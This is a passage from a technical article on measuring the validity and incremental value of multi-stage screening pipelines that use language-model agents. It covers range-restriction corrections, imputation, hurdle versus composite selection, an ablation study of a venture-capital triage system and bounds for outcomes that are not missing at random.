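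The first step is to estimate the variance of the agent's score in the whole pool and its covariance with the screen's score. Among the 2,000 cases with both scores, the slope of the agent's score on the screen's score is 0.50. The screen's score has a variance of 1 in the whole pool, so the covariance there is 0.50 × 1 = 0.50. Among the 2,000 cases, the variance is 0.80 for the agent's score and 0.22 for the screen's score. Correcting for the screen's narrower spread adds 0.50² × (1 − 0.22) = 0.20 to the agent's variance, which brings it back to 1.

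Next comes the outcome. Let z be the screen's score, x the agent's score and y the outcome, and let b_z and b_x be the weights from the regression on both scores among the 500 accepted cases. Then, in the whole pool,

cov(z, y) = b_z var(z) + b_x cov(z, x).

This gives 0.267 × 1 + 0.267 × 0.50 = 0.40. The matching formula for the agent's score gives 0.267 × 0.50 + 0.267 × 1 = 0.40. The same method corrects the variance of the outcome from 0.83 among the accepted cases to 1 in the whole pool. The two covariances are therefore also correlations, and the correction has recovered both validities.

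A third hurdle adds one more round of the same steps. The R function *Multivariate select/correction for covariance matrices* does the matrix arithmetic for any number of variables.

Applying the single-cutoff formula to each score separately is simpler but gives the wrong answer, which in the example is 0.32 for the screen and 0.34 for the agent. Held and Foley, in *Explanations for Accuracy of the General Multivariate Formulas in Correcting for Range Restriction*, found the same kind of error in real data. They used the test scores of 147,288 US Navy applicants and treated a mechanical comprehension test as the outcome. Every applicant had taken that test, so the true correlations were known. When they selected on two other scores and corrected each one separately, the corrected correlations were substantially too low over most of the range of selection rates. Correcting for both scores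 together was generally more accurate, but gave values that were too high when selection was very strict.

### Expectation-maximisation

Analysts have to rewrite the formulas whenever an organisation adds or removes a stage. Mendoza and colleagues therefore recommend two general computing methods from research on missing data. Both rest on the same assumption that outcomes are missing at random.

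*Expectation-maximisation*, or EM, starts with a guess at the means, variances and covariances in the whole pool, then repeats two steps until the estimates stop changing. The expectation step uses the current estimates to work out what each missing value should be on average, given the case's observed values. The maximisation step recalculates the means, variances and covariances from the completed data.

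With the correct values from the example, an application that scores one standard deviation below the mean on the screen has an expected agent score of −0.5 and an expected outcome of −0.4. EM also accounts for the variance around that expected outcome, which is 0.84, so this case contributes (−0.4)² + 0.84 = 1.00 to the average squared outcome rather than 0.16. Without the added variance, every filled-in outcome would lie exactly on the regression line and the estimated correlation would be too high.

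EM yields *maximum likelihood* estimates, the values that make the observed data most probable. The Pearson–Lawley formulas yield the same estimates when the missing-data pattern is monotone. EM is more useful when the pattern has gaps, for instance because the agent crashed on some applications that had passed the screen.

EM's main drawback is that it gives no standard errors. An analyst can get them by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing many random samples with replacement from the original 10,000 cases and running EM on each. Formulas also exist for simple cases. Allen and Dunbar's *Standard Errors of Correlations Adjusted for Incidental Selection* derives large-sample approximations for the three-variable correction, but these cover one selecting variable rather than a series of stages.

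### Multiple imputation

*Multiple imputation* fills in the missing values at random several times and uses the differences between the results to measure uncertainty. For the two-stage pipeline, it works as follows.

1. Fit the regression of the agent's score on the screen's score among the 2,000 cases that have both. Draw a line and an amount of scatter at random from those that the data make plausible.
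2. Give each of the 8,000 cases without an agent's score a value on that line plus a random error.
3. Fit the regression of the outcome on both scores among the 500 accepted cases, draw from it in the same way, and fill in the 9,500 missing outcomes.
4. Calculate the validities from the completed set of 10,000 cases.
5. Repeat all of this, perhaps 20 times, and average the validities.

The standard error combines two kinds of variation. Let W be the average squared standard error within the completed datasets, B the variance of the estimates between them, and m the number of datasets. The total variance is

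T = W + (1 + 1/m)B,

and its square root is the standard error. In the example, the standard error within any one completed dataset is only about 0.008, because the dataset appears to contain 10,000 outcomes. But 9,500 of those are invented, and they differ from one dataset to the next. Once B is included, the standard error for the screen's validity is about 0.07, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.27 to 0.53.

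*Maximum likelihood multiple imputation* (2012) describes a faster variant that uses the best-fitting line every time instead of drawing one at random. This variant needs different standard error formulas because the ordinary ones assume that the line varies between datasets.

Imputation also suits yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an applicant turned out well. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, used logistic regression to estimate each missing case's probability of success. A case with a probability of 0.80 becomes a success in about 80% of the completed datasets. The method can therefore estimate the success rate among all applicants, which the rate among accepted cases cannot show. In simulated pools of 500 applicants with 20% selected, this estimate was nearly right on average but typically off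 by about 0.11 to 0.12 in a single pool, or 55 to 60 people. With 10% selected, the estimate was also too high by 0.07 or 0.08 on average.

*A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (2025) takes another approach, for medical pipelines in which only the final stage reveals the diagnosis. Its model represents the decision-maker's estimate of risk at each stage as well as the outcome. The model estimated risk across all patients more accurately than classifiers that ignored the stages.

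### A test with known answers

Mendoza and colleagues tried the methods on simulated data. They drew 300 cases from a population in which each pair of three variables correlated 0.50. They kept the top 200 on the first score, then the top 100 of those on the second, and deleted the values an employer would not have seen. The table gives the correlations that follow from their published results.

| Method | First score and outcome | Second score and outcome |
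|---|---:|---:|
| True value | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Accepted cases only | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Pearson–Lawley formulas | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Expectation-maximisation | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Multiple imputation, 10 datasets | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Multiple imputation, 20 datasets | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Every correction gave a better estimate than the accepted cases alone, but all the estimates were still too low. Much of the shortfall came from the regression weights, which should both have been 0.33 but were 0.21 and 0.32 among the 100 accepted cases. Even an unbiased regression can give inaccurate weights in a sample of 100, and the correction carries that error over to the whole pool.

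The standard errors from imputation reflect this. They were 0.11 for the first score's validity and 0.10 for the second's, so both intervals included 0.50. The two validities were equal, and a test correctly found no significant difference between them (p = 0.62).

Mendoza and colleagues describe imputation with 20 datasets as the most accurate method here, but a single sample cannot establish that. Imputation and maximum likelihood should give nearly the same answer, and the change from 0.30 to 0.40 between 10 and 20 datasets is probably noise from the random draws. The change suggests using many more than 20 datasets when most outcomes are missing, which takes little computing time on a modern computer.

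The methods differ little in larger comparisons. Pfaffel, Schober and Spiel (2016) simulated 5,000 pools of 500 applicants in *A Comparison of Three Approaches to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*. The formulas, maximum likelihood and imputation were equally accurate when selection used the score under study. When selection used another score, maximum likelihood and imputation were more precise than the formulas.

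### Skewed and few-valued scores

Like the single-cutoff formula, this correction requires linear relationships and even scatter, but not normal distributions. Skewed scores often go with curved relationships, however, and language models' scores are often skewed. *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) found that models grading academic articles tended to give skewed scores within a narrow range, so articles had to differ greatly in quality before their scores differed. In *Predicting Psychological Well-Being from Spontaneous Speech using LLMs* (2026), most of the models' scores were not normally distributed.

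Even mild skew in a score can bias the estimate of its validity. One of the Navy scores that Held and Foley used had a skewness of only −0.28, with applicants bunched towards the top. After selection on that score, the single-score formula overestimated its validity, and the error grew as selection became stricter. A nearly symmetrical score caused no such problem as long as selection kept at least 30% of applicants. Correcting for several other recorded tests at the same time largely removed the error, because their relationships with the outcome came closer to meeting the formula's assumptions. An organisation could similarly correct for sub-scores from the screen or facts from the application file.

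Scores with few distinct values are harder to work with. If a screen marks applications from 1 to 10 and passes those with 8 or more, the accepted cases have only three distinct scores, and the analyst must extend a line through three averages down to a score of 1. If nearly all accepted cases score 8 or 9, the analyst cannot tell whether the relationship between score and outcome is curved.

### Few outcomes and long extrapolations

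A corrected validity quickly becomes less precise as selection gets stricter. In simulations by Pfaffel, Schober and Spiel, the standard deviation of the error under direct selection was 0.06 with half of the applicants selected, 0.10 with 30%, 0.14 with 20% and 0.24 with 10%. They advise against correcting when selection keeps less than 30% of applicants, but also say that an uncorrected correlation is more likely to mislead than a corrected one.

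Their threshold comes from pools of 500, where selecting 10% leaves 50 outcomes, so it should not be taken as a general rule. In the two-score example, selection keeps only 5% but leaves 500 outcomes, and the standard error of 0.07 is tolerable for judging one stage. Comparing two stages requires more precision. The difference between the two corrected validities has a standard error of about 0.06, so the organisation could not reliably distinguish a validity of 0.40 from one of 0.50. If only 200 of those 500 people had ratings, the standard error would be about 0.10.

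With very few outcomes, the reported uncertainty can also be too low. Pfaffel and Spiel (2016), in *Accuracy of Range Restriction Correction with Multiple Imputation in Small and Moderate Samples*, simulated pools of 100 applicants with 20 selected and a true validity of 0.40. The corrected values were too low by 0.08 on average and had a typical error of 0.37, but the average standard error from imputation was only 0.30. For yes-or-no outcomes, many simulated samples were unusable because nearly everyone selected had succeeded.

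Neither method can make up for missing information, and researchers disagree about which copes better with small samples. Pfaffel and Spiel cite earlier studies that favour imputation, whereas *New Confidence Intervals and Bias Comparisons* (2013) argues the opposite. The results for pools of 500 tend to favour maximum likelihood. With 10% selected directly, its estimates were too low by 0.03 on average, compared with 0.06 for imputation.

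More outcomes from accepted cases reduce the sampling error, but the correction must still extrapolate just as far below the cutoff. When the screen keeps the top 20%, the average rejected application scores about 1.2 standard deviations below the cutoff, and no outcomes exist below it. Novick and Thayer (1969), in *An Investigation of the Accuracy of the Pearson Selection Formulas*, concluded that corrections were unsatisfactory even for moderate selection. Held and Foley found more favourable results, with every corrected validity closer to the truth than the uncorrected one. The two findings are compatible because a correction can improve a very poor estimate and still leave it far from the truth.

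Running the agent on a random sample of the applications that the screen rejected shows how the two scores relate below the cutoff, so that relationship no longer has to be extrapolated. The relationship between the scores and the outcome still does. The missing-data pattern is then no longer monotone, but EM and imputation can handle it.

### Changed models and unlogged overrides

Changing the cutoff during the year does little harm to validity estimates if the organisation logs each change, because the analyst can still use the recorded scores and dates to explain who passed. A period with a lower cutoff even helps, since it supplies outcomes for lower-scoring cases. However, the analyst should check that the mix of applicants did not change at the same time.

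A new model or prompt is a more serious change, because it produces a different score under the same name. *Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on search and recommendation, treats a language-model judge as a measuring instrument made up of the model version, prompt, rubric, scale, decoding settings and threshold. Evidence about one combination does not automatically apply to another. If the organisation runs the new version on its stored files, the correction must use both the old and new scores, because the old score determined who passed.

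Choosing cutoffs from the same data causes a subtler problem. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026) considers using a batch of past cases to set one stage's threshold, then calibrating the next stage on the cases that pass. Those cases helped determine the threshold that selected them, so they differ from new cases, which had no influence on it. Using a separate batch for each stage avoids the problem but leaves fewer cases per stage.

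Unlogged overrides undermine the missing-at-random assumption. Suppose a recruiter advances a low-scoring applicant after an impressive phone call, and the applicant does well. The log records only the low score and the good outcome. Enough such cases make the scores look less predictive than they are, and the correction extends that error to all 10,000 applications. Mendoza and colleagues note that the bias depends on how strongly the unrecorded factor affected selection and how closely it correlates with the recorded scores. Small departures from the assumption cause limited bias, especially if the analysis includes other variables related to the decisions. Methods exist for larger departures, but their results are sensitive to their own assumptions.

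Outcomes are also missing for people who leave before anyone rates their performance. Mendoza and colleagues suggest treating their departure as one more hurdle, which works if the organisation measured their performance before they left. For instance, the analyst can use a three-month rating and the earlier scores to fill in the missing twelve-month rating. Without any such measure, the analyst can ignore the departures only if they were unrelated to performance and to anything else that affects it.

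## Measuring what each stage adds

How much the investigating agent improves the organisation's decisions depends on how the organisation uses the agent's score and on what it would do without the agent. Corrected validities therefore do not measure this improvement.

### Two measures that can disagree

The usual measure of incremental validity is the change in R², the share of the variance in outcomes that the scores explain when a regression gives each its best weight. For two scores with validities r₁ and r₂ and a correlation of r₁₂ with each other,

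R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²).

If the screen and the agent each have a validity of 0.40 and their scores correlate 0.50, as in the earlier example, the two together have an R² of 0.213. The screen alone has an R² of 0.16, so the agent adds 0.053. An agent with the same validity but a score uncorrelated with the screen's would add 0.16. This calculation requires the correlations for the whole pool, because using those for the 500 accepted cases would reduce the agent's increment to 0.017.

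A more practical measure is the change in the mean outcome of accepted cases at a fixed acceptance rate. Suppose outcomes have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among all applications, and scores and outcomes are jointly normal. If an organisation accepts the top 5% on a score with validity R, the accepted cases have a mean outcome of 2.06R, where 2.06 is the mean standardised score of the top 5%. The screen alone gives a mean outcome of 0.40 × 2.06 = 0.83. The best combination of both scores has a validity of √0.213 = 0.46 and gives 0.95, a gain of 0.13 standard deviations.

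The acceptance rate has to stay fixed when measuring what a stage adds, because stricter selection by itself raises the mean outcome of those accepted. In *Predicting adverse impact and mean criterion performance in multistage selection*, De Corte, Lievens and Sackett (2006) calculated the results of a three-stage hiring process that kept 60%, 30% and then 10% of applicants. The mean outcome of those remaining rose from 0.218 after a biographical questionnaire to 0.492 after two tests and 0.795 after an interview. The later stages added only about 0.20 of this 0.58 rise, because an employer using the questionnaire alone to accept the top 10% would have reached about 0.59.

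The two measures rank stages the same way if the organisation collects every score for every case, combines them with regression weights and accepts from the top. Few pipelines work like that, and in the others a stage can raise R² but lower the mean outcome, because a regression can give a nearly useless score a weight near zero, while a cutoff on that score still rejects people. R² also averages over the whole pool, so an agent that catches fabricated credentials only in applications that would have failed anyway could explain some variance without changing any acceptances.

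### How a valid score can make decisions worse

Sackett, Dahlke and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity*, found that the gain from a second predictor can disappear when employers use unit weighting (adding up standardised scores with equal weight) or multiple hurdles rather than regression weights. Under either method, the two predictors together can even be less valid than the first alone.

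The condition for unit weights follows from the formula for the validity of an equally weighted pair:

r_c = (r₁ + r₂) / √(2 + 2r₁₂).

Adding the second score helps only if r_c is greater than r₁, which requires r₂ > r₁(√(2 + 2r₁₂) − 1). The table shows the minimum r₂ when the first score has a validity of 0.40.

| Correlation between the scores | Validity the second score must exceed |
|---:|---:|
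| 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 0.75 | 0.35 |

Murphy (2019), in *Understanding how and why adding valid predictors can decrease the validity*, generalised the result to many other non-optimal weightings. He attributes the loss to the trade-off between a predictor's validity and its correlation with the others, not to the difference in validities itself. In the table, a second score with a validity of 0.25 helps if it is uncorrelated with the first and hurts if the two correlate at 0.50.

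Such losses occur only when the second score is clearly weaker. In *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, Schmidt and Hunter (1998) reported a validity of 0.63 for cognitive ability combined with a work sample test. Together with their separate validities of 0.51 and 0.54, this figure implies that the two measures correlate at about 0.39. At that correlation, weighting them equally also gives 0.63. In a 2023 commentary, *Interpreting validity evidence*, Murphy concludes that several valid predictors together are typically, but not always, better than one.

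A weak stage does more harm when it is used as a hurdle. The next table compares ways of accepting 500 of the 10,000 applications when the screen's validity is 0.40. It covers an agent with the same validity and a weak agent with a validity of 0.15, whose score is uncorrelated with the screen's.

| How the organisation chooses the 500 | Files the agent reads | Mean outcome, equally valid agent | Mean outcome, weak agent |
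|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Screen's score alone | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Both scores, regression weights | 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Both scores, equal weights | 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Screen keeps 20%, agent's score decides the rest | 2,000 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Screen keeps 20%, both scores decide the rest | 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The weak agent raises R² by 0.02, but using it as a pass/fail stage after the screen lowers the mean outcome from 0.83 to 0.75. Because the agent rejects three quarters of the cases it receives, the organisation has to loosen the screen, which is much better at selecting cases, so that enough get through. If the screen passed 6% of applications and the weak agent rejected only a sixth of those, the mean would be 0.84, slightly higher than with the screen alone.

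De Corte and colleagues' calculations show the same thing with more realistic inputs. In their example, an employer hires 200 of 1,000 applicants. It has a cognitive test and a structured interview, each with a validity of 0.30, and can add a conscientiousness questionnaire with a validity of 0.18. The interview costs $100 per person, and the other two cost $35 each.

| Share kept by the cognitive test | By the questionnaire | By the interview | Mean outcome | Cost |
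|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | not used | 40% | 0.520 | $85,000 |
| 50% | 80% | 50% | 0.532 | $92,500 |
| 50% | 60% | 67% | 0.520 | $82,500 |
| 67% | 60% | 50% | 0.506 | $98,333 |
| 70% | 41% | 70% | 0.468 | $88,071 |

The questionnaire helps if it rejects few people and does harm if it rejects many. In the third row, it leaves the mean outcome unchanged but saves money by reducing the number of interviews, so a stage can be worth having even if it has no incremental validity.

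These results assume normal distributions and average validities from earlier research, which may not hold for a given employer. De Corte and colleagues therefore repeated the calculations 10,000 times with varying inputs. The ranking of the designs in the second and last rows was much more stable than their predicted outcomes. The second row's mean outcome ranged from 0.43 to 0.63 in the middle 90% of runs, but it was higher than the last row's in 98% of runs.

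### Hurdles or one combined score

A composite is compensatory, meaning that a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on another, whereas a hurdle rejects a case before later scores can offset a low one. Ock and Oswald (2018), in *The Utility of Personnel Selection Decisions*, describe compensatory selection as generally more reliable, but note that practitioners may still prefer hurdles because giving every applicant every test takes time and money. According to the textbook chapter *Usefulness of Selection Devices*, their simulations generally favoured composites in overall utility, even after accounting for the extra cost of testing.

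But the result depends on the costs. *Compensatory versus multiple-hurdle selection simulation*, a worked example for a statistics package, simulates hiring 100 of 500 applicants using three cheap measures and an expensive interview. Giving everyone all four measures and adding the scores yields a mean outcome of 0.586 and costs 500,000. Interviewing only the best 25% on the cheap measures yields 0.570 and costs 162,500. If one standard deviation of performance is worth 60,000 per hire, interviewing everyone adds about 100,000 in performance and costs 337,500 more. The gain is uncertain because the 0.570 comes from 1,000 simulated hires and has a sampling error of about 0.03.

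Sackett and Roth (1996), in *Multi-stage selection strategies*, likewise found no simple ranking of the designs. In the five-row comparison above, however, using both scores to choose among the 2,000 cases that pass the screen gives almost the full benefit of the composite with a fifth of the agent's work. Pipelines often discard the screen's score once a case has passed. Keeping it and combining it with the agent's score can improve selection without further model calls, provided the weights are sensible.

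### Why redundant stages can look independent

Correlating two stages' scores can be a badly misleading test of redundancy when only accepted cases are included, especially if the organisation selected on the sum of the two scores. In this test, a high correlation suggests that one stage repeats the other, and a low correlation suggests that each adds something of its own.

Suppose two standardised scores correlate r in the whole pool. Their sum has a variance of 2(1 + r) and their difference a variance of 2(1 − r). Selecting on the sum multiplies the sum's variance by some factor v below 1 and, with normal scores, leaves the difference alone. The correlation among accepted cases is then

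r′ = [(1 + r)v − (1 − r)] / [(1 + r)v + (1 − r)].

With r = 0.50 and the top half accepted, v is 0.363 and the correlation falls to 0.04. With the top 20% accepted, the correlation is −0.21. It falls because someone with a low score on one measure can only get in with a very high score on the other, so the accepted group contains many people who are strong on one and weak on the other.

Sackett and colleagues (2007) simulated this with 1,000 cases, and the correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.05. Hurdles lowered it much less. Rejecting the bottom quarter on one score and then the bottom third of the remainder on the other, which also keeps half the cases, left a correlation of 0.35. The usual single-score correction raised the 0.35 to 0.48, but it raised the 0.05 only to 0.07. The effect is greatest when the two scores have equal weight. Tripling the weight of one left a correlation of 0.13, and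 weighting it ten to one left 0.25.

Their real example is admission to medical and dental schools in Belgium, where about 30% of candidates passed. Among 1,787 students who had passed and enrolled, a science knowledge test and a cognitive ability test correlated only 0.13, although such tests usually correlate strongly. The schools had selected students by a total score that included both tests, and the researchers had that total for each student. Correcting for selection on the total raised the correlation to 0.46, whereas the single-score correction gave 0.16.

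An analyst who overlooks this will usually overstate what the second stage adds. In the example with two validities of 0.40, the true increment in R² is 0.053. Using a correlation of 0.05 between the scores instead of 0.50 raises the apparent increment to 0.145, which makes the second stage look valuable even though it largely overlaps with the first.

The organisation can use two safer tests. It can run both stages on the same unselected set of files and correlate their scores, which requires no outcomes. It can also regress outcomes on both scores among the accepted cases, because selection on those scores does not bias the regression weights. A weight near zero for the agent means its score adds little to the screen's. In the two-stage example, the agent's true weight is 0.27. With 500 outcomes, its standard error is about 0.09, which is small enough to distinguish the weight from zero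 but too large to estimate it precisely.

### DealsFlow, a pipeline for venture capital

Incremental validity is harder to measure in a working language-model pipeline. *DealsFlow* (Tang and Carson, 2026) evaluated a pipeline that the UK fund manager Sapphire Capital Partners uses to sort young companies' applications for investment.

An analyst uploads a company's pitch deck. A language model extracts the basic facts, and code fetches the company's entry in the official register and runs up to ten web searches. In the triage stage, the model rates six categories from 0 to 100, including the founders, the market and traction with customers, and code computes a weighted average. Applications that pass triage go to more expensive agents. The system can reject an application by itself if the score falls below a threshold, but only people can approve an investment.

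Two checks within triage can lower the score but never raise it. The *evidence ceiling* caps the scores of four factual categories when the model finds no support for them outside the deck. The cap is 78 for an early-stage company, 70 if the stage is unknown and 60 for a growth-stage company. The *sceptic* is another call to the same model. It looks for specific contradictions or implausible claims and can take up to 20 points off any category.

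The fund supplied records of 243 investments made between 2015 and 2026. The main analysis used the 142 that were at least three years old. Of these, 43 had been written off and 22 were worth more than twice the money invested. Tang and Carson scored every deal with and without each check. They measured the Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders, between the score and the investment's *multiple* (its total value divided by its cost).

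| Method | Correlation with multiple | AUC, survivors against write-offs | AUC, above 2× against the rest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model without checks | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Ceiling only | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Sceptic only | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Ceiling and sceptic | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Share of factual categories with outside support | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Regression on sector, stage and first cheque | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

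The full pipeline's correlation was 0.070 higher than the unchecked model's (95% interval 0.035 to 0.105). Most of that gain came from the sceptic, which raised the correlation by 0.067 when added to the version with the ceiling. Adding the ceiling to the sceptic produced no clear gain in correlation (0.016, interval −0.006 to 0.040), but it improved the AUC for investments above 2× by 0.029 (0.011 to 0.051). The ceiling may therefore help identify the best companies, although correlation was the primary measure and the AUC result was one of several secondary comparisons.

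It is unclear why the sceptic helped. It used a second model call, and Tang and Carson did not test other uses of that call, such as a reviewer that could also raise scores or a second independent rating. Averaging two equally good ratings multiplies their correlation with the outcome by √(2 / (1 + ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between the ratings. If repeated ratings correlated 0.90, averaging would raise the correlation with the outcome from 0.381 to only 0.391. Averaging would match the sceptic's 0.435 only if ρ were as low as 0.53. Repeated runs would show how much of the gain averaging could explain, but Tang and Carson scored each deal only once per configuration.

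A stage can also be useful by saving time. In a separate test on 20 new applications, DealsFlow cut analysts' time from 44.7 to 18.9 minutes per application, including the time spent checking and correcting its reports. Fourteen of the 20 reports needed at least one correction. The test did not compare the quality of the analysts' final assessments, so it does not show whether their decisions improved.

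### Missing outcomes and hindsight in the fund's data

The fund has no outcomes for the applications it rejected, and the outcomes of many of its recent investments are still pending. It had written off none of the 73 investments it made in the last two years and still valued 81% of them at cost, but it had written off about 30% of its investments that were at least three years old. Across all 243 investments, the year of investment alone separated survivors from write-offs with an AUC of 0.72, which is higher than the AUC of any version of the model on the older investments.

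Restricting the analysis to older deals removed this advantage for write-offs, where the AUC for year of investment fell to 0.45. The restriction worked less well for large gains, which take longer. Only 7 of the 93 investments aged three to five years had passed 2×, compared with 15 of the 49 older ones, and year of investment still had an AUC of 0.64 for that outcome. Older companies have also had longer to build a public record, which counts in their favor in the ceiling. Part of the ceiling's gain in picking winners could therefore reflect age. A fixed follow-up period would remove this problem but miss later successes.

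Hindsight is a more serious problem. The decks were the original ones, but the web searches had no date limit and the register showed each company's current status. The model's training data ran to May 2026, after most of the outcomes, so it may have included what became of some companies. Investments that later exceeded 2× had outside support for 64% of their factual categories, compared with 38% for write-offs. This difference could come from evidence that real customers left early on, or from evidence that appeared after a company succeeded.

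Hindsight could inflate the ablation results as well as the overall score. With the sceptic alone, the average score fell from 67.5 to 63.3 for write-offs but only from 79.8 to 78.6 for investments above 2×. A skilled critic would produce that pattern, but so would one that had read about a company's collapse, and the sceptic received the same undated evidence. The share of categories with outside support correlated only 0.22 with the multiple, so the amount of evidence does not explain the model's performance, but its content might. Scoring new applications now and waiting for their outcomes would avoid the problem.

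### Why a range-restriction correction is out of reach

The correlation of 0.45 applies to companies that the fund's analysts and investment committee had approved before the model scored them. In the working pipeline, the model scores companies first, so the figure is weak evidence of how well triage works as a first screen. It is closer to a measure of what the score adds after the committee has chosen.

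Correcting the figure to cover all applicants would require the spread of their DealsFlow scores. The paper gives means and standard deviations for funded companies in each outcome group, which together imply a standard deviation of about 11 points across the 142 deals, but it gives none for rejected applicants. Let U be the ratio of the standard deviation among all applicants to that among funded companies. If the simple formula for direct restriction applied, a U of 1.2 would raise 0.45 to 0.52, and a U of 2 would raise it to 0.71. The data don't favour either ratio, but running triage on the fund's rejected decks would supply the missing spread.

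The simple formula would be the wrong one to use anyway, because the committee chose these companies by its own judgement, which makes the restriction indirect. Correcting for indirect restriction would need the committee's ratings of both funded and rejected companies. The nearest substitute is the size of the first cheque, but it exists only for funded companies and did not separate write-offs from survivors (AUC 0.51). Investment multiples also violate the formula's assumption of a linear relationship with even scatter. Across the whole portfolio, ten companies held half the total value, while 47 investments were worth nothing.

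### Removing a stage in practice

An *ablation* removes a component and measures what changes. In DealsFlow's ablation, every version scored the same 142 deals from the same evidence, so comparing versions deal by deal cancels much of the chance variation between companies. A single AUC in this study has a margin of about 0.10 either way, but the paired comparison could detect the sceptic's 0.028 improvement in AUC for write-offs. The paired intervals don't include variation between runs of the model. Measuring that would require repeated runs on saved evidence.

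The effect of removing a whole stage is harder to estimate because the later stages then receive different cases. In the earlier example of two equally valid scores, suppose the organisation accepts everyone who passes the agent. Without the agent, it would accept the screen's top 500. Only about 190 of those passed the agent, so about 310 have no outcome. The logs contain both scores for these 310 cases, so the regression fitted to accepted cases can predict their outcomes. That prediction assumes that outcomes are missing at random and extrapolates the regression below the agent's cutoff.

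Two ablations are therefore useful. The first keeps the cases fixed and measures how well the scores rank them with and without the stage. The second passes the changed set of cases through the rest of the pipeline and compares the final acceptances, using estimated outcomes where none were observed. The second is closer to what would happen if the organisation removed the stage, particularly if a later agent behaves differently without the earlier one's notes. The final number of acceptances should be the same with and without the stage, and the comparison should include any change in the later stages' workload.

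A stage's measured gain can depend more on the baseline than on the stage itself. In the two-score example, the agent accepts a quarter of the cases that pass the screen, and their mean outcome is 0.91. Choosing a quarter at random instead would give 0.56, so the agent appears to add 0.35. Replacing the agent with a stricter cutoff on the screen would give 0.83, which reduces the gain to less than 0.09. An organisation deciding whether to pay for the agent should compare it with the stricter cutoff, because that is the alternative it already has.

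The order in which stages enter the comparison also changes how much each appears to add. *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), reports a proposal to measure other methods against structured interviews instead of cognitive tests. With the 2022 validities of 0.42 for interviews and 0.31 for tests, and a correlation of 0.31 between them, adding the interview to the test raises R² by 0.116, while adding the test to the interview raises it by only 0.036.

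Removing one stage at a time can hide the value of two overlapping stages. If two scores each have a validity of 0.40 and correlate 0.95, dropping either one alone reduces R² by only 0.004, but dropping both reduces it by 0.164. An analyst who saw only the single removals might discard both. With two or three stages, it is feasible to test every combination, as Tang and Carson did with their two checks, the ceiling and the sceptic. The ceiling added 0.003 to the correlation without the sceptic and 0.016 with it. Reporting both figures avoids choosing an order in which to add the checks.

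## Evaluation when decisions used unrecorded information

An agent may open an applicant's portfolio, find that the work is copied and return only the word "reject". A human reviewer may turn someone down after an awkward phone call and not record the call. In both cases, the reason for the rejection helps to predict the outcome but is missing from the log, so outcomes are *not missing at random*. The corrections and imputation methods described so far give wrong results in this situation, and collecting more logs of the same kind doesn't fix them.

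### How imputation goes wrong

Suppose the agent reviews 2,000 applications, half with a high screen score and half with a low one, and the organisation accepts everyone the agent passes. The agent searches for evidence of strong past work, which is a good sign of later success, but logs only its decisions. It passes 400 high scorers, most of whom have strong past work, and 100 low scorers, all of whom do.

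| | High screen score | Low screen score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accepted | 400 | 100 |
| Accepted and did well | 280 (70%) | 75 (75%) |
| Rejected, but would have done well | 240 (40%) | 155 (17%) |
| Good applications in total | 520 (52%) | 230 (23%) |

The organisation never sees the last two rows. An analyst who imputes the missing outcomes from accepted cases with the same score will assume that 70% of the 600 rejected high scorers and 75% of the 900 rejected low scorers would have done well. This gives 1,095 good applications among the rejected, when there were actually 395. It also makes the screen look slightly worse than chance, because low scorers appear more likely to be good than high scorers, when high scorers were actually more than twice as likely to be good.

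The imputation fails because it estimates the wrong quantity. The analyst needs P(Y | X), where Y is the outcome and X is the recorded data. A model trained on observed outcomes instead estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), where D = 1 is a favourable human decision (*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, 2018). The two are equal only if outcomes are missing at random. Testing the model on held-out accepted cases would not reveal the problem, because 70% and 75% are the correct rates for those cases.

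### Bounds without assumptions

The original three-stage pipeline caught between 1.5% and 100% of the good applications, depending on how many of the 9,800 applications with missing outcomes were good. These bounds hold no matter what the decisions of the screen, the agent and the panel were based on.

Bounds are narrower for late stages, where fewer cases lack outcomes. The panel accepted 200 of its 500 applicants, and 150 of them did well. Anywhere from none to all of the 300 it rejected could also have done well, so it accepted between 150 / 450 = 33% and 100% of the good applicants who reached it. The next table shows how further assumptions narrow this range. For simplicity, all 500 applicants have the same recorded data.

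| Assumption about the 300 rejected applicants | Good applicants among them | Share of good applicants the panel caught |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0–300 | 33–100% |
| They would succeed no more often than those accepted | 0–225 | 40–100% |
| Their odds of success differ by a factor of at most 5 | 113–281 | 35–57% |
| Their odds of success differ by a factor of at most 2 | 180–257 | 37–45% |
| Their success rate is the same (missing at random) | 225 | 40% |

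The second row only rules out a panel that does worse than a lottery, so it leaves the range very wide. Most of the narrowing comes from limiting the odds. Among accepted applicants the odds of success are 3 to 1. With a factor of 2, the odds among rejected applicants lie between 1.5 to 1 and 6 to 1, which means a success rate between 60% and 86%. In general, if accepted cases succeed at rate p and the factor is Γ, the rate among rejected cases with the same recorded data lies between

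p / (p + Γ(1 − p)) and Γp / (1 − p + Γp).

Nobody can estimate Γ from the logs, because it describes outcomes that the logs lack. An analyst can get a rough sense of its size by leaving out an important recorded factor, such as the agent's score, and measuring how much the predicted odds for accepted and rejected cases then differ. But an unrecorded factor could matter more than any recorded one, so it is better to report results for several values of Γ and state the value at which the conclusion changes.

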